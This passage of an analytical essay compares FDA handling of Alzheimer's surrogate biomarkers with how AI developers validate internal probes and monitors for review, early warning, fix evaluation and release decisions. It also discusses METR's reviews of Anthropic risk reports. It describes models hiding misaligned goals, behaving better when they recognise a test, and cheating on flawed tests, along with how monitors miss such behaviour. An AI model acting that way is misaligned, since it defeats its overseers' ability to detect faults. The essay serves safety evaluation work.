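Finally, developers can change the marker itself. A drug that clears amyloid may have other effects, and Ferrara points out that researchers cannot set a particular internal state in a person and then ask about it. In a model, developers can remove or replace the activation along a probe's direction and see whether the behaviour persists. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* recommends this kind of test because a large enough push along a merely correlated direction can also change behaviour. These experiments help explain why a probe works or fails, but they can't replace the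 comparison across training changes, because training can change many other parts of a model at once.

Testing a thousand exact copies of a model can show precisely what one training change did to it. It can't show, however, whether the next change will have the same effect. A developer may also replace the model within months and have to repeat much of the validation, whereas human brains change very little from one decade's drug trials to the next.

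## Which internal measurement suits which safety decision?

Different safety decisions need different internal measurements, because a probe that detects harmful conversations well can still be poor at measuring whether a training change helped. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades and deal with it partly by setting stricter conditions when the evidence is weaker.

### How regulators match evidence to decisions

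The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fully approve a drug based on its effect on a validated surrogate. If the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the FDA can grant accelerated approval, which lets the company sell the drug while running a confirmatory trial. The FDA created this route in 1992, largely with HIV drugs in mind, and reserves it for serious conditions. It accepts a greater risk of approving a useless drug so that patients don't wait years for a useful one, and it relies on the confirmatory trial to limit how long a mistake lasts.

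The best-known dispute over this arrangement concerns aducanumab, the antibody that slowed decline at its high dose in EMERGE but not in ENGAGE. In November 2020, ten of 11 outside advisers to the FDA voted that EMERGE could not serve as the primary evidence that the drug works, and the other was uncertain. They viewed the biomarker evidence more favorably. Five agreed that Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease, six were uncertain and none disagreed.

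In June 2021 the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval for its effect on amyloid, a basis for approval it had not asked its advisers about, and three of them resigned. FDA officials acknowledged that the clinical results left uncertainty, but pointed out that amyloid fell further with higher doses and longer treatment.

This was a weak defence, because almost nobody doubted that aducanumab removed plaque. A surrogate is useful when researchers don't yet have outcome data, but Biogen had already measured decline in two large trials, with conflicting results. The later phase 3 successes of lecanemab and donanemab make the FDA's reliance on amyloid look better, but the agency didn't have those results in 2021.

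Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, decided separately in 2022 to pay for amyloid antibodies with accelerated approval only for patients in clinical trials, with wider coverage for any that won full approval. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial before it could settle whether the drug works. The trial had been due to report by 2030. The company said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

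Lecanemab followed the same route much more successfully. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in January 2023 for its effect on amyloid in a phase 2 trial. By then the phase 3 trial had finished and shown slower decline on the CDR-SB. All six advisers voted that this confirmed a benefit, and the FDA granted full approval in July. An amyloid scan also can't show whether a drug is safe. The FDA declined to give donanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because too few patients had taken it for a year to assess its safety. It granted full approval in 2024, after the phase 3 trial.

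So the FDA has accepted lower amyloid as a reason for provisional approval, but has relied on clinical outcomes for full approval. This is consistent with its *Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2024), non-binding guidance for the stages before overt dementia, which was still a draft in July 2026. The Hospitalist notes that the 2018 version suggested biomarkers might be useful only for choosing trial participants. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA issues a revised draft guidance for drug development in early AD* quotes the newer position that the agency has accepted lower amyloid on PET as a reasonably likely surrogate "in certain circumstances".

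According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, whether a surrogate is acceptable under the draft depends on the stage of disease, the trial population, how the drug works and what treatments already exist. The FDA also recommends that companies include clinical outcomes in their trials, even if they plan to seek accelerated approval first. It would generally not accept a better score on some cognitive tests, such as recalling a word list, unless patients also functioned better in a meaningful way.

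### Four decisions about AI systems

AI developers have no comparable rules for internal measurements, but they make decisions that differ in similar ways:

| Decision | What the measurement must do | What to test it against |
|---|---|---|
| Which runs should someone review? | Catch most harmful runs with few false alarms | Labelled runs from ordinary use |
| Should training pause for a fuller test? | Change early enough for the developer to act | The later behaviour of models that still pass |
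| Did a fix work? | Fall when the rate of harm falls | The results of many earlier fixes |
| Is the model safe to release? | Rarely be low in a dangerous model | Models that are dangerous in many ways, including ones that hide it |

The measure with the strongest concurrent correlation is a natural choice for the first decision, because the reviewer wants to know whether a run is harmful now. Doctors can similarly use tangles to judge how far a patient's disease has advanced. A strong concurrent correlation may help little with the other decisions.

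Suppose probe A detects the typical wording of harmful replies, so its score matches current behaviour closely but stays at zero until a model misbehaves. Probe B matches current behaviour loosely, but its score rises 50 training steps before the misbehaviour starts. A is better for choosing runs to review, and B is better for early warning. Neither is necessarily good for judging a fix. For example, training that only taught the model to phrase harmful replies differently would lower A's score without making the replies less harmful.

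### Choosing runs to review

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The share of flagged runs that are harmful is therefore

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

The probe is still useful for review because it reduces the number of runs someone would have to read to find a harmful one from about 10,000 to about 106. But it would be a bad basis for blocking users automatically, since the developer would block more than 100 harmless runs for every harmful one.

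Better sensitivity would hardly change this. If the probe caught all 100 harmful runs, the share of flagged runs that are harmful would rise only to 0.99%. For half of the flagged runs to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. If a developer tests 1,000 harmless runs and sees no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,500 would take about 31,500 harmless runs with no false alarms.

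Developers who want to screen runs should therefore compare probes at the false-positive rate they can afford, and not by AUROC.

### Warning during training

An early warning has to leave enough time to check it and respond before the harm occurs. If a full behavioural test takes as long as 20 training steps, a signal that comes 10 steps before the behaviour appears is too late to prevent it. This may not matter much, because a developer can usually go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose only some computing time. Lead time matters more if the model could do damage during training, for example because its tasks give it access to outside systems.

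False alarms are less of a problem than in screening because each one leads only to an extra test. A developer could reasonably accept many of them to get earlier warnings.

An early warning can also be correct while the danger is still low. A recent example is based on capabilities, not activations. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers several catastrophic risks, including those from AI that automates AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and companies' safety claims, reviewed this part with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already.

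Both judgements can be correct, just as a healthy person can have amyloid and a low risk of dementia within the next year. An early warning is supposed to come while risk is still low, so low current risk is not a good reason to ignore it.

### Judging whether a fix worked

To judge a fix by its effect on a probe, a developer needs evidence of a trial-level association. Where this evidence is incomplete, developers could follow the model of accelerated approval. They could use the new version provisionally, in settings where they can undo a mistake, and set a date by which a behavioural test has to confirm the improvement. The date matters because a confirmatory test can otherwise go unfinished. Aducanumab's maker had nine years to complete its trial and ended it early. A 2022 US law lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Developers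 could similarly start the behavioural test before they deploy the new version, and return to the old one if the new version fails the test or the deadline passes without a result.

The other lesson from aducanumab is that a surrogate shouldn't override a direct measurement of the outcome. If a good behavioural test finds no improvement after a fix but the probe score falls, the developer should investigate the discrepancy rather than conclude that the fix worked.

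### Clearing a model for release

A release decision depends on how well a low probe score rules out a fault, whereas screening depends mainly on what a high score means. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious hidden fault, and a probe gives low scores to 95% of the models without one. If it gives high scores to 95% of faulty models, a low score reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to about 0.6%. If it gives high scores to only half of the faulty models, a low score reduces that chance only to about 5.5%.

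The probe's sensitivity, which is very hard to measure, therefore largely determines how reassuring a low score is. Each faulty model counts as one case, however many of its runs the developer examines. To show with 95% confidence that a probe detects at least 95% of faulty models, a developer could test it on 59 separately trained faulty models, and the probe would have to detect all of them. Researchers would have to create most of these faults deliberately, so the result might not apply to an accidental fault that nobody had anticipated.

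A low score also means less if training has pushed the model towards it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on the risks of contamination, where a model has seen its tests during training, and "Goodharting", where training has made it better at passing them without making it safer. A developer who wants to use a probe for release decisions therefore has good reason to keep it out of training.

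### Combining measures

Doctors and researchers often combine measures of Alzheimer's disease. In 2016, a group led by Clifford Jack introduced the A/T/N system, which records separately whether amyloid (A), tau (T) and neurodegeneration (N) are abnormal, giving eight possible profiles. Amyloid indicates whether the Alzheimer's process is present, and tau helps show how far it has advanced. Neurodegeneration, such as shrinkage on MRI, indicates damage but not its cause, so someone with a shrunken hippocampus and normal amyloid may well have another disease.

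A profile could be useful for a model too. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained almost stopped cheating when they closed the loopholes, but it kept the ability to exploit the flawed tests. A developer who recorded ability and behaviour separately would have seen that the cheating could return.

Combining the measures into one alarm is a different use, and the rule for combining them matters a great deal. The table is for two hypothetical monitors that each catch 80% of harmful runs, wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and make mistakes independently of each other. As before, 100 of a million runs are harmful.

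| Rule for flagging a run | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Share of flagged runs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Either monitor | 96 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Both monitors | 64 | 100 | 39% |

Automatic blocking is best triggered only when both monitors raise an alarm, because false alarms do the most harm there. In a release decision a missed fault is worse, so an alarm from either monitor should be enough. Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whether to require tau as well as amyloid before predicting decline.

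Combining monitors helps much less if they make the same mistakes, as two probes trained on the same labels and activations often would. Pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text makes more sense.

### Is an abnormal measurement already the disease?

In 2024, an Alzheimer's Association working group, again led by Jack, published criteria that define the disease by its biology. An abnormal result on one core biomarker, such as amyloid PET or a sufficiently accurate p-tau217 blood test, is enough for a diagnosis, even without symptoms. Tau PET then helps determine the stage. The group did not recommend testing outside research for people without symptoms.

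Dementia specialists in the International Working Group rejected this definition the same year. They would diagnose Alzheimer's only in people who have both symptoms and abnormal biomarkers, and would describe most healthy people with amyloid as "at risk". They use "presymptomatic" for people whose lifetime risk is extremely high, such as carriers of the mutations that cause inherited Alzheimer's.

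Supporters of the biological definition point out that doctors diagnose diabetes and many cancers before patients feel ill, and that waiting for symptoms may miss the best time to treat. Critics reply that many people with amyloid will die without ever developing dementia, and that a diagnosis can cause distress and affect things like insurance. Both sides can accept the same estimates of these people's risk, but they disagree about whether a risk of that size should be called Alzheimer's disease.

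I think the critics' term fits most healthy people with amyloid better, at least until a treatment has been shown to help them.

 Before then, the label changes little that a doctor can do, while the risk figure tells the person more.

Developers face a similar choice of words when a model behaves well but has a high internal score. Calling the model "deceptive" treats the score as the fault itself. "At risk" is more accurate for cases like the versions of GPT-4o in which the toxic persona feature had risen while the misalignment score was still 0%. It gives developers a reason to test the model in more situations without assuming what they will find.

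### What METR accepted from Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what evidence currently persuades an outside evaluator that a model is safe enough to use. The most detailed public example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made four general claims about this model, and METR rated each one:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the analysis | METR's view |
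|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

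The second and third claims correspond to the two parts of a release decision. METR accepted that the assessment had found nothing, but was unsure whether it would have detected a problem if one existed. Its main worry was that a model may recognise an artificial test and behave better because of it (evaluation awareness). METR also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more. METR noted that Anthropic had never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals.

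Internal measurements served as supporting evidence. Anthropic based the second claim on an assessment that included interpretability investigations, simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. Its case for the third claim also included exploratory interpretability work, but METR concluded that the evidence, taken together, did not strongly support that claim. METR's two major disagreements concerned the strength of the alignment evidence and the lack of convincing upper limits on what the model could do, not the interpretability work itself.

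METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. That record is evidence about the outcome itself, like the results of a confirmatory trial, but a developer can get it only after release.

By October, the case rested even more on the models' limited capabilities. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because of those limits and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version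 also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Their agreement rested mainly on limited capabilities, so internal measurements can't have been the main reason for it. None of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument is specifically about internal measurements. The closest is a supporting claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment. Anthropic combines this with three other claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the training these models received, to conclude that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

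Combining the four kinds of evidence adds less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each one independently halved the odds of misalignment, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 16. But if all four would miss a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, they would do little to rule out that kind of model. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

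Internal measurements could be especially valuable for detecting whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, because its behaviour may not show this. But a probe for evaluation awareness would need the same checks as any other probe, and at least one turned out to be detecting a tag in the prompt.

The argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited will also weaken as models improve, and developers will then need better evidence about alignment. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, so Cotra wants companies and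 outside evaluators to publish much more of the underlying evidence. For a probe, that could include how many dangerous models it was tested on, how many it missed, and how often it raised a false alarm in ordinary use.
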